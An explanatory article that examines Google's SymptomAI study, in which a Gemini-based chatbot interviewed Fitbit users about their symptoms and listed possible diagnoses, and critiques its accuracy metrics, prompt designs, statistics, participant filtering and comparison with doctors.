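# Google's SymptomAI study of AI symptom interviews and diagnosis

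## What SymptomAI is and what the study set out to test

SymptomAI is an experimental chatbot that interviews people about their symptoms and then lists conditions that could be the cause. Researchers at Google built it on Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the company's language models, and tested it on 13,917 Fitbit app users in the United States. For 517 of the conversations, family doctors read the transcript and wrote their own lists. The diagnosis that participants reported receiving from a healthcare provider appeared more often in the chatbot's lists than in the doctors' lists. A major limitation of this comparison is that the doctors could not meet the participants or ask them questions, which is much of a doctor's work.

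The chatbot was live in the app from June 2025 to 17 April 2026. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in a preprint published on 5 May 2026 and revised on 10 May. The two versions differ in places, and much of the press coverage drew on the earlier one. Google announced the study on 22 July in a post on the Google Research site, *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), written by two of the preprint's authors. All 33 of the preprint's authors did the work at Google, so one company made the model, designed the test and analysed the results.

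Gemini 2.0 was the newest version available when the study began. The team chose the Flash variant because it replies quickly, which helps keep people in a chat. Google has released several newer models since, and the main accuracy figures come from a model that was already out of date when the preprint appeared.

### Lists, diagnoses and two kinds of accuracy

A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) describes how doctors reach one by combining the patient's history with a physical examination, investigations and procedures. A chatbot has only the history. Breda and colleagues defend relying on it alone by citing older studies, which estimate that the history provides the basis for 75 to 80% of diagnoses.

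Suppose a man tells the chatbot that he feels sick and has had a pain under his right ribs since a heavy dinner last night. The chatbot ends the conversation by listing five possible diagnoses, in this order: indigestion, acid reflux, gallstones, stomach ulcer, pulled muscle. His doctor orders an ultrasound and finds gallstones. Two weeks after the chat, the app asks him what the doctor said, and he types "gallstones". The researchers treat this reported diagnosis as the correct answer when they score the chatbot's list.

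Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the reported diagnosis comes first in the chatbot's list, so his case counts as a miss. Top-5 accuracy is the share in which it appears anywhere among the five, so his case counts as a hit, the same as if gallstones had come first.

Across the 1,228 participants who reported a usable diagnosis, SymptomAI's top-5 accuracy was 72.6% and its top-1 accuracy was 43.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later Google model, judged whether each reported diagnosis matched an entry on SymptomAI's list. In about three cases out of ten, the diagnosis was on the list but not in first place. Top-5 accuracy probably matters more for a patient who wants to know what to raise with a doctor, and top-1 accuracy for a patient who reads only the first entry and acts on it.

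Top-5 accuracy also has no penalty for wrong entries. One participant described an urgent need to urinate, pain in the lower abdomen and cloudy urine. The chatbot listed urinary tract infection, interstitial cystitis (a chronic painful bladder condition), bladder stones, ovarian cyst and dehydration. The participant later reported a urinary tract infection, so the case counts as correct on both measures, regardless of the other four entries.

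### Why the authors wanted real users

Language models had already done well at diagnosis, but on cases written by doctors and other experts. McDuff and colleagues, also at Google, gave a model 302 difficult case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in 59.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for clinicians working without any aids. Such reports are orderly and average about a thousand words. Many other tests use vignettes, which are short cases that experts write to test diagnosis. The writer knows the answer, and has already decided which facts matter and described them in medical language.

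Patients don't describe their symptoms as fully as vignettes do. One SymptomAI participant opened with the single word "Fatigue". The chatbot asked how long it had lasted, whether it came and went, how severe it was and whether there were other symptoms. The participant replied "Headache". The reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, an autoimmune disorder of the thyroid gland, which would be hard for anyone to identify from those two words. A vignette about the same disease would almost certainly mention weight gain and sensitivity to cold.

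Breda and colleagues measured how much this matters by running Gemini on both kinds of material. Its top-5 accuracy was 91.5% on 50 vignettes that other researchers had written for testing symptom checkers, 81.6% on 301 of the journal cases, and 72.6% on the study's own conversations. They attribute the lower accuracy on the conversations to the ambiguity of what lay people say.

That is surely part of it, but the 19-point drop between vignettes and conversations has other possible causes. The writer of a vignette sets the right answer in advance, whereas a participant's reported diagnosis can be vague, out of date or mistaken, so a sensible list of diagnoses may be scored as a miss. The mix of illnesses also differs. The 72.6% figure includes people who talked to a version of the chatbot that wasn't instructed to ask them questions.

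There was other evidence that patients' own words are a problem. When lay people acted out written scenarios with a chatbot, it was less than half as accurate as when it was given the scenarios directly. But those people were describing somebody else's illness, and they might do better with their own, which they can feel. In October 2025, Sayres, Hao and colleagues wrote in *Towards Better Health Conversations* that they knew of no study in which lay people had used a working AI system on their own health problems, as opposed to a simulation of one. By then, SymptomAI had been collecting such conversations for about four months.

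### Older symptom checkers, and a comparison to avoid

Software for self-diagnosis is much older than current chatbots. Symptom checkers are websites and apps that take a user's symptoms and return possible causes, advice on how urgently to seek care, or both. The standard reference on their quality is *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015), which tested 23 free tools with 45 vignettes. The tools listed the right diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and among their first 20 suggestions in only 58%.

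Later work found similar accuracy in other tools. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, reviewed nine studies of diagnostic accuracy and found that symptom checkers listed the right diagnosis first in 19 to 38% of cases. Physicians did far better when the team behind the 2015 audit compared them with the audited tools on 43 vignettes, putting the right diagnosis first 72.1% of the time, according to the systematic review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*.

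Breda and colleagues cite the 34% from the 2015 audit when arguing that their results compare favourably with earlier tools. SymptomAI's 72.6% doesn't show that accuracy has doubled, because it is a top-5 figure, which counts a correct diagnosis anywhere in the first five, while the 34% is a top-1 figure, which counts only the first.

| Who or what made the list | Cases | Diagnosis in first place | Diagnosis in a longer list |
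|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom checkers, 2015 | 45 vignettes | 34% | 58% (first 20) |
| Physicians | 43 vignettes | 72.1% | 84.3% (first 3) |
| Symptom checkers, 2020 (median tool) | the same 45 vignettes as in 2015 | 45.5% | 71.1% (first 10) |
| SymptomAI | 1,228 people's own complaints | 43.2% | 72.6% (first 5) |

Comparing only first-place diagnoses, 43.2% against 34%, removes one problem, but the cases may still differ in difficulty. The 2020 row of the table comes from *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022), which repeated the 2015 audit on the same vignettes. The median tool put the right diagnosis first slightly more often than SymptomAI did. It is more likely that the apps had easier cases than that an ordinary app from 2020 equals a language model that reaches 91.5% with five guesses on a different set of vignettes.

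Schmieding and colleagues warn that vignettes may overstate a tool's accuracy in ordinary use, because real patients enter their complaints less reliably and more ambiguously than a researcher copying from a prepared text. They add that the 45 vignettes had been public for years, so developers could have tuned their apps to them. The numbers cannot show whether SymptomAI is better or worse than the older tools, though most readers of the table will probably suspect it is better.

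Auditors can avoid confusion by reporting each measure separately, as Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021) did in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* with "listed first", "in the top five" and "listed at all". Researchers had also tested such tools on real patients before SymptomAI. Fraser, Cohan and colleagues (2022) studied one in an emergency department in *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*. The SymptomAI study is new in its scale and in its use of free conversation instead of a form. Breda and colleagues believe theirs is the largest evaluation so far of generative AI for assessing symptoms among people with real complaints.

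### Three questions with three different designs

The study tested whether a chatbot diagnoses better when it asks more questions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five groups, or "arms," each with a different agent. The agents ran on the same model with different instructions. The base agent answered as an ordinary chatbot would, and its instructions didn't tell it to ask questions. The other four had to get more information from the participant. The only hypothesis Breda and colleagues state in the preprint is that at least one of these questioning agents would have significantly higher top-5 accuracy than the base agent.

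This is also the only question in the study that the researchers tested by randomizing participants. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance, so a difference in accuracy between them is good evidence about the effect of the instructions. But the researchers could score accuracy only for the people who later reported a diagnosis, about 9% of the total, and randomization does not guarantee that these people are alike across groups.

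The study also compared the agents' diagnosis lists with doctors' lists. Every participant talked to the chatbot, and none were sent to a doctor instead. Two family doctors each wrote a list from the transcript, and a third ranked and scored all three lists without knowing who had written which. The abstract calls this a "blinded randomized comparison", where "randomized" refers to the order in which the third doctor saw the lists. The agents' lists did better, with an odds ratio of 2.47, where 1 would mean no difference.

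Because SymptomAI and the doctors worked from the same conversation, the comparison is a fair test of which diagnoses better from a given transcript. In the preprint's conclusion, the researchers also claim that SymptomAI's "end-to-end" performance, meaning the interview and the diagnosis together, is superior to that of board-certified clinicians. The study cannot support that claim because the doctors conducted no interviews. In the July announcement, Breda and Sunshine left the superiority claim out of the matching sentence and acknowledged that doctors might have gathered different information if they had led the conversation.

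The study also tested whether the chatbot's diagnoses agree with data from wearable devices. If the chatbot tells someone that they probably have influenza, their Fitbit data should show signs of physical strain, such as a faster resting heart rate or more broken sleep. Breda and colleagues treated the first condition on each participant's list as the diagnosis and compared these labels with more than 500,000 days of recordings, across nearly 400 conditions. Because the method needs no doctor or reported diagnosis, they could apply it to the whole study population. But without either of these, agreement is only limited evidence that a diagnosis is correct, since a raised heart rate fits many infections besides influenza.

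## How five versions of the agent questioned people, and whether asking helped

The five agents differed only in their prompts, the written instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. Breda and colleagues print all five prompts in an appendix, and in several places these don't match the description of the agents in the preprint's main text.

### The instructions

The base agent's prompt is a few lines long. The researchers told the model that the user would describe symptoms and that it could respond as it normally would, steering the user back if the conversation moved away from health. Under the prompt's exit criterion, the conversation ends once the agent has given a list of possible conditions and has no more questions. So the base agent had a hint that it should produce a list, but no instruction about how long the list should be or how much to ask first.

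The other four prompts are much longer and share a set of instructions. The agent may ask at most two questions per reply. Once it has its answers, it says "Thank You, I have what I need", summarises the person's account, and lists five potential diagnoses with a one-sentence reason for each. It then adds a notice headed "Urgent Medical Attention", recommending immediate care if the symptoms or one of the listed conditions clearly call for it. The base prompt doesn't include this notice.

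Two of these agents work from the standard questions medical students learn for taking a "history of present illness", the story of how a complaint began and developed. The prompt for the fixed agent (arm 2) refers to ten questions but lists only eight. They cover what the symptoms are and when they started, how severe they are, how often they come, what makes them better, what makes them worse, other medical conditions, risk factors such as family history, and the effect on daily life.

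According to the main text, the fixed agent asked its questions regardless of what the user had said, but its prompt instructs it not to ask for anything the person has already told it. In the researchers' examples, someone who has said that the symptoms began two hours ago shouldn't be asked when they began, and someone who complains of tiredness shouldn't be asked where on the body it is. "Fixed" therefore means that the agent has a set list of questions and skips any the person has already answered.

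That makes it very similar to the flexible agent (arm 3), which covers the same topics in its own words. The flexible prompt adds a question about accompanying symptoms such as fever or chills. It also lists several dozen complaints, from brain fog to a runny nose, for which the agent shouldn't ask for a severity score.

The last two agents choose their own questions. Their design comes from Wayfinding AI, an earlier research chatbot from Google. The researchers told them to think step by step about which information would best narrow the possibilities, and to take into account symptoms the person denies having. If a person has no fever, for example, conditions that usually cause fever move down the list. The live-list agent (arm 4) gives its best five diagnoses at every turn, then asks its next questions. The final-list agent (arm 5) gives its diagnoses only at the end.

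| Agent | What it asks | Limit on length | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (arm 1) | Whatever it normally would | None | No set number or moment |
| Fixed (arm 2) | Eight standard questions, minus those already answered | Six turns | Five, at the end |
| Flexible (arm 3) | The same topics in its own words, plus accompanying symptoms | Six turns | Five, at the end |
| Live-list (arm 4) | Its own choice | Six turns | Five, at every turn |
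| Final-list (arm 5) | Its own choice | No firm limit | Five, at the end |

The missing turn limit in the last row looks like an oversight. The other three questioning prompts require a list of diagnoses after six turns, but the final-list prompt only has the agent apologise and give up if the person has answered nothing by then. The main text also describes some of the agents as enforcing a minimum number of turns, but none of the prompts sets one, so an agent could finish after two questions if the user's first message was very detailed.

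The researchers also prompted the two free-questioning agents to "prioritize specificity over prevalence", that is, to prefer conditions that fit the person's particular combination of symptoms even when those conditions are less common. This instruction matters for the results, and it is slightly strange for everyday complaints, where the common illness is usually the right one.

### A bladder infection and a year of fatigue

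The preprint includes two sample conversations, one that the reviewing doctors rated high quality and one they rated poor. In the high-quality conversation, about the urinary tract infection, the person named the main symptoms in the first message. The agent asked when the symptoms had started and how often they occurred, and the person said they had begun three days earlier and were nearly constant. The agent also asked for a pain score and whether anything helped, and the person rated the pain a 3 and said using the bathroom helped briefly.

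In its third reply, the agent asked about fever, chills, changes in the urine, existing conditions and similar past episodes. The person reported only more frequent urination. In its fourth reply, the agent asked about risk factors, family history and the effect on daily life. It then stopped asking questions, summarised the answers and listed urinary tract infection as the most likely diagnosis. It advised seeking medical attention as soon as possible because an untreated infection can reach the kidneys.

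Breda and colleagues don't say which agent this was. The question about fever and chills and the closing question about daily life match the flexible prompt best. The interview is tidy, but it is weak evidence that interviewing helps, because the first message already described a textbook bladder infection. An agent that asked nothing would probably have ranked the same condition first.

In the poor conversation, the person opened with "Fatigue" and continued with "Headache". The agent then asked five more questions, about where the headache was, what it felt like, how bad it was, how long it lasted and what came with it. The person answered none of them and went back to the first set of questions, writing that the fatigue had lasted about a year and sometimes interfered with daily activities.

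At this point the agent stopped asking questions. It named four groups of possible causes (medical conditions, mental health conditions, lifestyle and medications) but gave no ranked list. It suggested seven to eight hours of sleep, a healthy diet, exercise, less stress and seeing a professional, who could order blood tests. The medical conditions included "thyroid disorders", which covers the reported Hashimoto's disease. But the doctors who scored the lists counted only a clinically identical condition as a match, so they would almost certainly have scored this as a miss.

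This was very likely the base agent, since it broke the two-question rule in its first reply and finished without five diagnoses. It still sent nine bullet points of questions in two replies, but it pursued the headache instead of the fatigue and stopped asking when the answers were short. A questioning agent would have had turns left and would have had to name five conditions. It might also have reached the standard question about family history, which matters because thyroid disease often runs in families. So the arms differed more in whether the agent asked a few questions at a time, kept going, and committed to a list at the end than in whether it asked questions at all.

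### The questioning agents were more accurate

Breda and colleagues compared each questioning agent with the base agent using a chi-squared test. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two agents were equally accurate. They also pooled the two agents with standard questions and the two with free questioning.

| Agent | p-value against the base agent | Top-5 accuracy of the pair |
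|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.003 | 77.51% (with flexible) |
| Flexible | below 0.001 | 77.51% (with fixed) |
| Live-list | 0.003 | 72.07% (with final-list) |
| Final-list | 0.022 | 72.07% (with live-list) |

All four beat the base agent at the usual threshold of 0.05, and Breda and colleagues call all four improvements significant in the July announcement. But making four comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0125 here, and the final-list agent's p-value of 0.022 is above that. The preprint doesn't mention a correction here, which is odd because the team used this kind of correction for its wearable data. The main hypothesis is still supported, since it only required at least one questioning agent to do better and the flexible agent's p-value is below 0.001.

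According to the preprint, the questioning strategy gave "an average of 27.57% higher accuracy" than the base agent. The text doesn't specify whether this means 27.57 percentage points or a relative gain of 27.57% over the base agent's score, and it doesn't state that score. The questioning agents averaged about 75%, so the base agent scored roughly 47% if the gain is in percentage points, or 59% if it is relative.

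The p-values rule out the relative reading of the gain. The comparison between 77.51% and 72.07% has a p-value of 0.235, which fits a sample of about 430 people across the four questioning agents, or a little over a hundred each. That matches the 517 conversations that doctors scored, not the full 1,228, and leaves fewer than 90 people for the base agent. If the gain were relative, the two free-questioning agents would have beaten the base agent by 13 or 14 points. With groups of this size, a gap like that would give a p-value of at least about 0.07, but the reported values are 0.003 and 0.022.

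Reading the gap in percentage points fits the p-values only if the base group was small, around 40 people. With 80 or 90, the p-values would have been lower. The best estimate of the base agent's accuracy is therefore about 47%, though this is reconstructed from rounded numbers. If that is right, about 28 more people in every hundred had their diagnosis on the list when the agent interviewed them, which is a very large effect for a change of prompt. But with only about 40 people in the base group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 44 points.

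### How much of the gap comes from missing lists?

An agent that names five conditions has an advantage on top-5 accuracy. Only the questioning agents had to name five, so part of the gap between them and the base agent may have nothing to do with what people said in the interview. The preprint is inconsistent about what the base agent was told. Breda and colleagues write in the methods that its prompt included an instruction to provide a list of diagnoses, but they write in a later footnote that it had no special instruction to produce one at the end. The prompt itself mentions a list only in the exit criterion, and the fatigue conversation shows how easily the agent could finish without a proper one.

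Breda and colleagues tried to correct for this in a second comparison of the five arms, covering all 1,228 people with a usable diagnosis. For base conversations that had no list, they had a model write five diagnoses from the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored everything. This is a sensible correction because it gives the base agent's transcripts five guesses, like the others, so any remaining gap should come mostly from what the conversations contained. The researchers point out that it makes the base agent look better than it was. Unfortunately, they present the results only in a chart. The text has no accuracy figure for any single arm and no significance test, so the p-values they quote in support of asking questions all come from the comparison without the correction.

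A comparison with doctors gives a better reason to think that missing lists don't fully explain the base agent's low score. Two doctors wrote five diagnoses for every transcript in the scored sample, so their lists were never missing. If the base agent had scored badly mainly because it failed to give lists, the doctors should have beaten it on its own conversations, but the agents' lists were more accurate than the doctors' in all five arms. If the base agent scored about 47%, the doctors scored below that on the same transcripts, which suggests that those transcripts didn't contain enough information to diagnose accurately.

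But the questioning prompts changed several things at once. They told the model to act as an expert diagnostician or a highly skilled medical assistant and to summarize the illness before committing to diagnoses, and two of them told it to think step by step. Any of these instructions could improve the list of diagnoses even if the user gave no extra information. A sixth arm, using the base prompt plus one line requesting five diagnoses at the end, would have better separated the effect of the questions from that of the format.

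### Who was left to score

About 40,000 people enrolled, but only 13,917 completed a conversation, and far fewer reported a usable diagnosis. People could drop out for reasons connected to their agent, which would undo the balance from random assignment. Someone with a mild cold and little patience might finish a short chat with the base agent but abandon a six-turn interview. The people who remained with the questioning agents would then be more patient, more ill, or better at describing their symptoms, any of which might raise accuracy.

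Selection could also have made the base agent look better. When choosing conversations for the doctors, the team favoured complete ones that ended in a list and removed those with too little content for any diagnosis. That would remove the base agent's worst conversations. The small base group suggests that something like this happened. If the researchers assigned equal numbers of people to the five agents, the sample should include about as many people for the base agent as for each questioning agent. It has over a hundred for each questioning agent, but fewer than 90 and perhaps only 40 for the base agent.

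Breda and colleagues checked for selection bias by comparing people who reported a diagnosis with everyone else on age, gender, weight and type of illness, and found small differences. But they don't report this comparison separately for each agent, which is what matters when comparing the agents. A table showing how many people started with each agent, finished, and reported a diagnosis would help a lot.

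The agent could also have affected the diagnoses that people reported. Participants saw its list before most of them answered the follow-up survey, and someone who has read the names of five specific conditions may mention one to the doctor or remember the doctor's diagnosis in those words. The base agent's looser answers would have less of this effect. The effect is unlikely to explain much of the 28-point gap, but it would widen it.

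It seems likely that the questioning agents were better than the base agent, partly because they got better information from users. The exact figure of 27.57 is much less reliable.

### Standard questions against free questioning

In the preprint, Breda and colleagues also call free questioning "comparable" to the standard questions, because the difference between 72.07% and 77.51% wasn't statistically significant. They take this as a sign that the model can conduct a good interview without a script.

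The sample of about 430 people was too small to tell the two methods apart, so the p-value of 0.235 doesn't show that they are equal. The data are consistent with anything from a 3-point advantage for free questioning to a 14-point advantage for the standard questions. Fourteen points would be half of the gap that the preprint treats as its main finding about prompts. To show equivalence, researchers normally decide in advance how small a difference they would ignore, then recruit enough people to rule out a larger one.

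The agents differed in more than their questions. The two free-questioning agents were also told to prefer specific conditions to common ones. If that rule pushed an ordinary tension headache off the list to make room for something rarer, accuracy could fall even after a perfect interview. One of the two also lacked the instruction to give a list after six turns. There is weak evidence that the agents with standard questions were more accurate, but the questions may not be the reason.

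### When lay people describe a case to a chatbot

The best-known evidence that users are the weak point comes from a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R) identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in Britain, some of whom worked through a scenario with one of the chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search. People with a chatbot identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

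Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed on the brain. One mentioned a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly sent this person to hospital. The other described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot suggested lying down in a dark room. A follow-up question might have changed the chatbot's advice. The fixed and flexible agents had to cover a set of standard questions, including how the pain began and how severe it is.

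The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and that its replies were hard to use because they mixed good and bad recommendations. User error seems to account for about half of the mistakes, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a physician's commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, Ranji also mentions models that focused too much on a single term or responded inconsistently to similar symptoms. More thorough interviews would help fill in missing facts, but they wouldn't necessarily fix these model errors.

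The Oxford trial's 34.5% is the share of cases in which participants themselves named a relevant condition after the chat. People who received the right answer but missed it or didn't believe it therefore counted as failures. Breda and colleagues present the fall from 94.9% to 34.5% as a fall in the AI's accuracy, which isn't quite what the trial measured. The SymptomAI study scores the agent's list and doesn't test what people took away from it. Comparing its 72.6% with Oxford's 34.5% would therefore favor SymptomAI, because a list can contain the right diagnosis without the reader picking it out.

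According to CNA, OpenAI replied that the model in the Oxford trial was no longer in use and that its current models answer health questions much better. The Oxford participants were also acting out invented cases, a weakness that the SymptomAI study avoids. But unlike the Oxford trial, the SymptomAI study had no control group of people who tried to work out their illness without a chatbot, so it can't show whether even the best of the five agents left people better informed than a web search would.

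### Wayfinding AI and whether people will answer

An interview only works if people answer the questions, which was the main subject of the Wayfinding AI research. *Towards Better Health Conversations* describes four studies with a total of 163 people, who all brought their own health questions. In the first, ten people tried a version that answered at once and another that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight preferred the version that asked questions first. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

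The second study went less well. The chatbot now put its questions inside long answers, and only one person in ten answered the questions directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and another thought they were rhetorical questions to think over alone. In response, the team put the chatbot's questions and answers in separate columns. Half of the twelve people in the third study preferred this layout to a single column.

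In the last study, 130 people each used both Wayfinding AI and plain Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, for at least three minutes. Wayfinding AI's first reply contained a specific clarifying question in 87.7% of conversations, while 90.1% of plain Gemini's first replies contained no questions. This result, from a newer model than the one Breda and colleagues used, supports their claim that ordinary chatbots leave the user to guide the conversation. On questions about the cause of symptoms, conversations averaged 4.96 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with plain Gemini. On other health topics, the difference in length wasn't significant.

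People rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them than plain Gemini. Despite these ratings, they were neutral about which they would rather use next time. The study can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the two-column layout, since plain Gemini had only one column. It also didn't measure whether anyone got a correct diagnosis. The SymptomAI study did measure this. The Wayfinding team cites earlier work in which telling models to ask clarifying questions made their performance worse, so it wasn't obvious beforehand whether asking would help.

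SymptomAI adapted the approach. Wayfinding AI could ask up to three questions per turn, *Towards Better Health Conversations* explains, while the SymptomAI agents could ask two. The team had also trained Wayfinding AI with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own replies, whereas SymptomAI relied on prompts alone. The live-list agent still gave a provisional answer at every turn, listing five diagnoses with explanations before its next questions. There is no sign that this order hurt accuracy, although the second Wayfinding study gave reason to expect that people would overlook questions placed after an answer. The live-list agent beat the base agent with a p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.022 for the agent that saved its list for the end. One possible reason is that people who left a live-list conversation early had already received five diagnoses, while those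 who left the final-list agent early had received none.

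## Finding participants and learning their actual diagnoses

The accuracy figures depend on participants telling the researchers what a healthcare provider had diagnosed, and most participants never did.

### From 40,000 sign-ups to 517 cases

About 40,000 Fitbit users enrolled in the study. Breda and colleagues report how many remained at each later stage.

| Group | People | Share of those who completed a conversation | Main use in the study |
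|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | About 40,000 | | |
| Completed at least one conversation | 13,917 | 100% | Comparison with Fitbit data |
| Reported a usable diagnosis | 1,228 | 8.8% | Accuracy as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Had their conversation reviewed by doctors | 517 | 3.7% | Comparison with doctors |

Roughly two-thirds of the people who enrolled never completed a conversation. Enrolling took only a tap on an "I agree" button, so many of them probably looked around and left, which makes the loss less alarming than it would be in a drug trial. In the July announcement, Breda and colleagues give 13,917 as the number enrolled, so people who read only the announcement won't learn of this loss. The preprint also uses 13,917 for both people and conversations, although participants could use the chatbot as often as they liked.

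Roughly 14,000 people talked to the chatbot, but the comparison with doctors covered only 517, or about 1.3% of those who enrolled. That is still enough to show a clear difference between lists written from the same transcripts. The bigger concern is that people with a diagnosis to report may not have been typical of everyone who used the chatbot.

### Recruitment through the Fitbit app

The researchers recruited people through a notification in the Fitbit app, where the chatbot was called "Symptom checker". It was one of several experimental features in the app's Fitbit Labs section. According to Google's *What is Fitbit Labs*, a help page for users, participants had to be adults in the United States who used the app in English on an Android phone. They also needed a Google account, had to let Google use their Fitbit data for research and product development, and could join only if an offer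 appeared in their app. Participants were not paid.

Advarra, an outside ethics board, approved the study. Participants consented in the app, on a form stating that the study was observational research, not medical care, and that using the chatbot didn't make them patients.

Before the launch, Fitbit told users that the tool was for days when they were "feeling a bit off", and gave "my head hurts" and "I feel tired" as examples of what to type. But the help page also invited people to describe new, changing or chronic symptoms, including past ones, and encouraged them to try different sets of symptoms. Some of the 13,917 people may therefore have described an old illness, or made one up to see what the chatbot would do. This matters most for the comparison with Fitbit data, which depends on people being ill around the day of the chat.

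The participants were not representative of the country's population. Of the 13,917 participants, 68.3% were women, 57% were between 30 and 49 years old, and only 5% were 70 or older. The 517 whose conversations went to doctors included 39 people aged 70 or older, too few to show how the agents and doctors compare on elderly patients. The researchers took these details from Fitbit profiles, which gave no information on ethnicity or education. Partly because of these gaps, they also tested the chatbot on answers from a separate survey panel of the general population.

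### How the app collected diagnoses

After showing the list of possible conditions, the app asked participants whether they had already seen a healthcare provider about their symptoms. Those who had seen one could report the diagnosis immediately. The others got a notification two weeks later asking for an update. In both cases, the diagnosis was whatever the participant typed into a text box.

Two weeks is enough time to diagnose a bladder infection, which usually takes one visit and a urine test. It is often too short for a thyroid disorder or an autoimmune disease, where someone may wait for an appointment, then blood tests, then a specialist. People who were still waiting when the notification came had no diagnosis to report, so the accuracy figures don't include them. Most of the people counted with slow-to-diagnose conditions had probably been diagnosed before they opened the chatbot.

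### Filtering the cases

Many of the answers and conversations were unusable, so the researchers applied three filters before sending cases to the doctors:

- The participant had to have written at least ten words across the whole conversation.
- A Gemini model had to judge that the conversation contained enough for a plausible attempt at a diagnosis.
- A Gemini model had to judge that the reported diagnosis was usable. An answer such as "yes, I was diagnosed", which doesn't name a condition, failed.

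The researchers set the minimum at only ten words to keep a realistic range of good and bad conversations, so the filters left some poorly described cases in the sample. The person who opened with "Fatigue" and then "Headache" wrote only twelve words in total, and that conversation still reached the doctors.

The Gemini check on conversations is more questionable, since SymptomAI is itself a Gemini model. If Gemini couldn't find a plausible diagnosis in a conversation, SymptomAI had probably done badly on it too, so removing these cases would raise its measured accuracy. It would probably raise the doctors' accuracy as well, because they worked only from the same text. The filter could favour SymptomAI over the doctors only if it removed conversations in which a doctor could have found a plausible diagnosis but Gemini could not. There may have been a few, but probably not enough to change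 the result. Knowing how many cases each filter removed would help to settle this.

Some odd answers seem to have remained among the 1,228 reported diagnoses. When Breda and colleagues sorted the diagnoses by type of illness, 89 fell into a "Non-Medical" group, which covers injuries, social problems and vague complaints, as well as misplaced text and answers that made no attempt at a diagnosis. But SymptomAI's lists matched 61 of the 89, which suggests that most of them named a real condition.

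### Whether the 517 were a random sample

Breda and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of how they chose the 517 cases. In the results, they write that they sampled the cases at random from the participants who had reported a diagnosis. In the methods, they write that 517 cases had passed the filters when the doctors' review began, and 1,228 by the end of the study. On the second account, the doctors received every case available when their review began, without sampling.

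The second account is more detailed and explains where the number 517 came from, so it is probably correct. If so, the doctors reviewed the earliest cases, and people who respond first to an invitation may be keener users than those who join later. The study began in June, so if the review started in the autumn, the doctors would also have seen few cases of winter flu.

The early cases look much like the full set, at least in age and gender. Women were 75.0% of the 517 early cases and 76.9% of the full 1,228, and people under 50 were 64% and 63%. The mistaken use of "random" matters mainly because it suggests that the study was protected against hidden differences, which it wasn't.

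### How a reported diagnosis can be wrong

Participants may have misremembered or misunderstood what the provider told them. The researchers' instructions to the model that scored the lists include examples of the answers they expected. One participant might report "poor sleep hygiene" when the provider may have diagnosed insomnia. Another might report the doctor's diagnosis but plainly doubt it, in which case the model had to use the doctor's diagnosis.

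A diagnosis can also seem correct at first and later prove wrong. Suppose a woman sees her doctor after a week of exhaustion, and the doctor suspects a virus. She reports "viral infection" in the two-week survey. Three months later she is still exhausted, and a blood test shows an underactive thyroid. If the chatbot had listed thyroid disease and no infection, the study would have scored its list as a miss, even though the list included the right diagnosis.

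The provider's diagnosis may also be wrong. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 to 15% of clinical encounters result in a diagnostic error. If that share of the reported diagnoses were wrong, a perfect diagnostician who named one condition per case would score 85 to 90%. Listing five conditions would raise the score, because the true condition and the mistaken one often resemble each other and could both be on the list.

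Such errors can also raise the chatbot's score. A rushed provider may settle on the most common explanation, and a language model working from a brief description may do the same. If both make the same wrong diagnosis, the study counts the chatbot's list as correct.

These errors in the reported diagnoses matter less for the comparison with doctors than for the accuracy figures themselves. The study scored the agents' lists and the doctors' lists against the same reported diagnosis, so a garbled or outdated answer usually lowers both scores. Random errors would therefore tend to hide a real difference between the agents and the doctors, and are unlikely to create a false one. Accuracy figures such as the 72.6% could be several points too low or too high.

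### People who already knew their diagnosis

The design allows for two other problems. The study didn't measure either of them, so their size is a matter of judgement.

Some participants already had a diagnosis when they described their symptoms. The July announcement mentions only the survey sent two weeks after the chat, which suggests that all the diagnoses came later. But the app had a button for people who had already seen a provider, and Breda and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have drawn on years of experience with a chronic illness.

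Knowing the diagnosis changes how people describe their symptoms. Someone newly ill might write "bad headaches and my eyes go funny". Someone whose neurologist diagnosed migraine years ago is more likely to mention a throbbing pain on one side, with zigzag lines beforehand and nausea afterwards, because doctors have asked about these things. The second description is close to a textbook case, and the study was meant to test the chatbot on harder descriptions.

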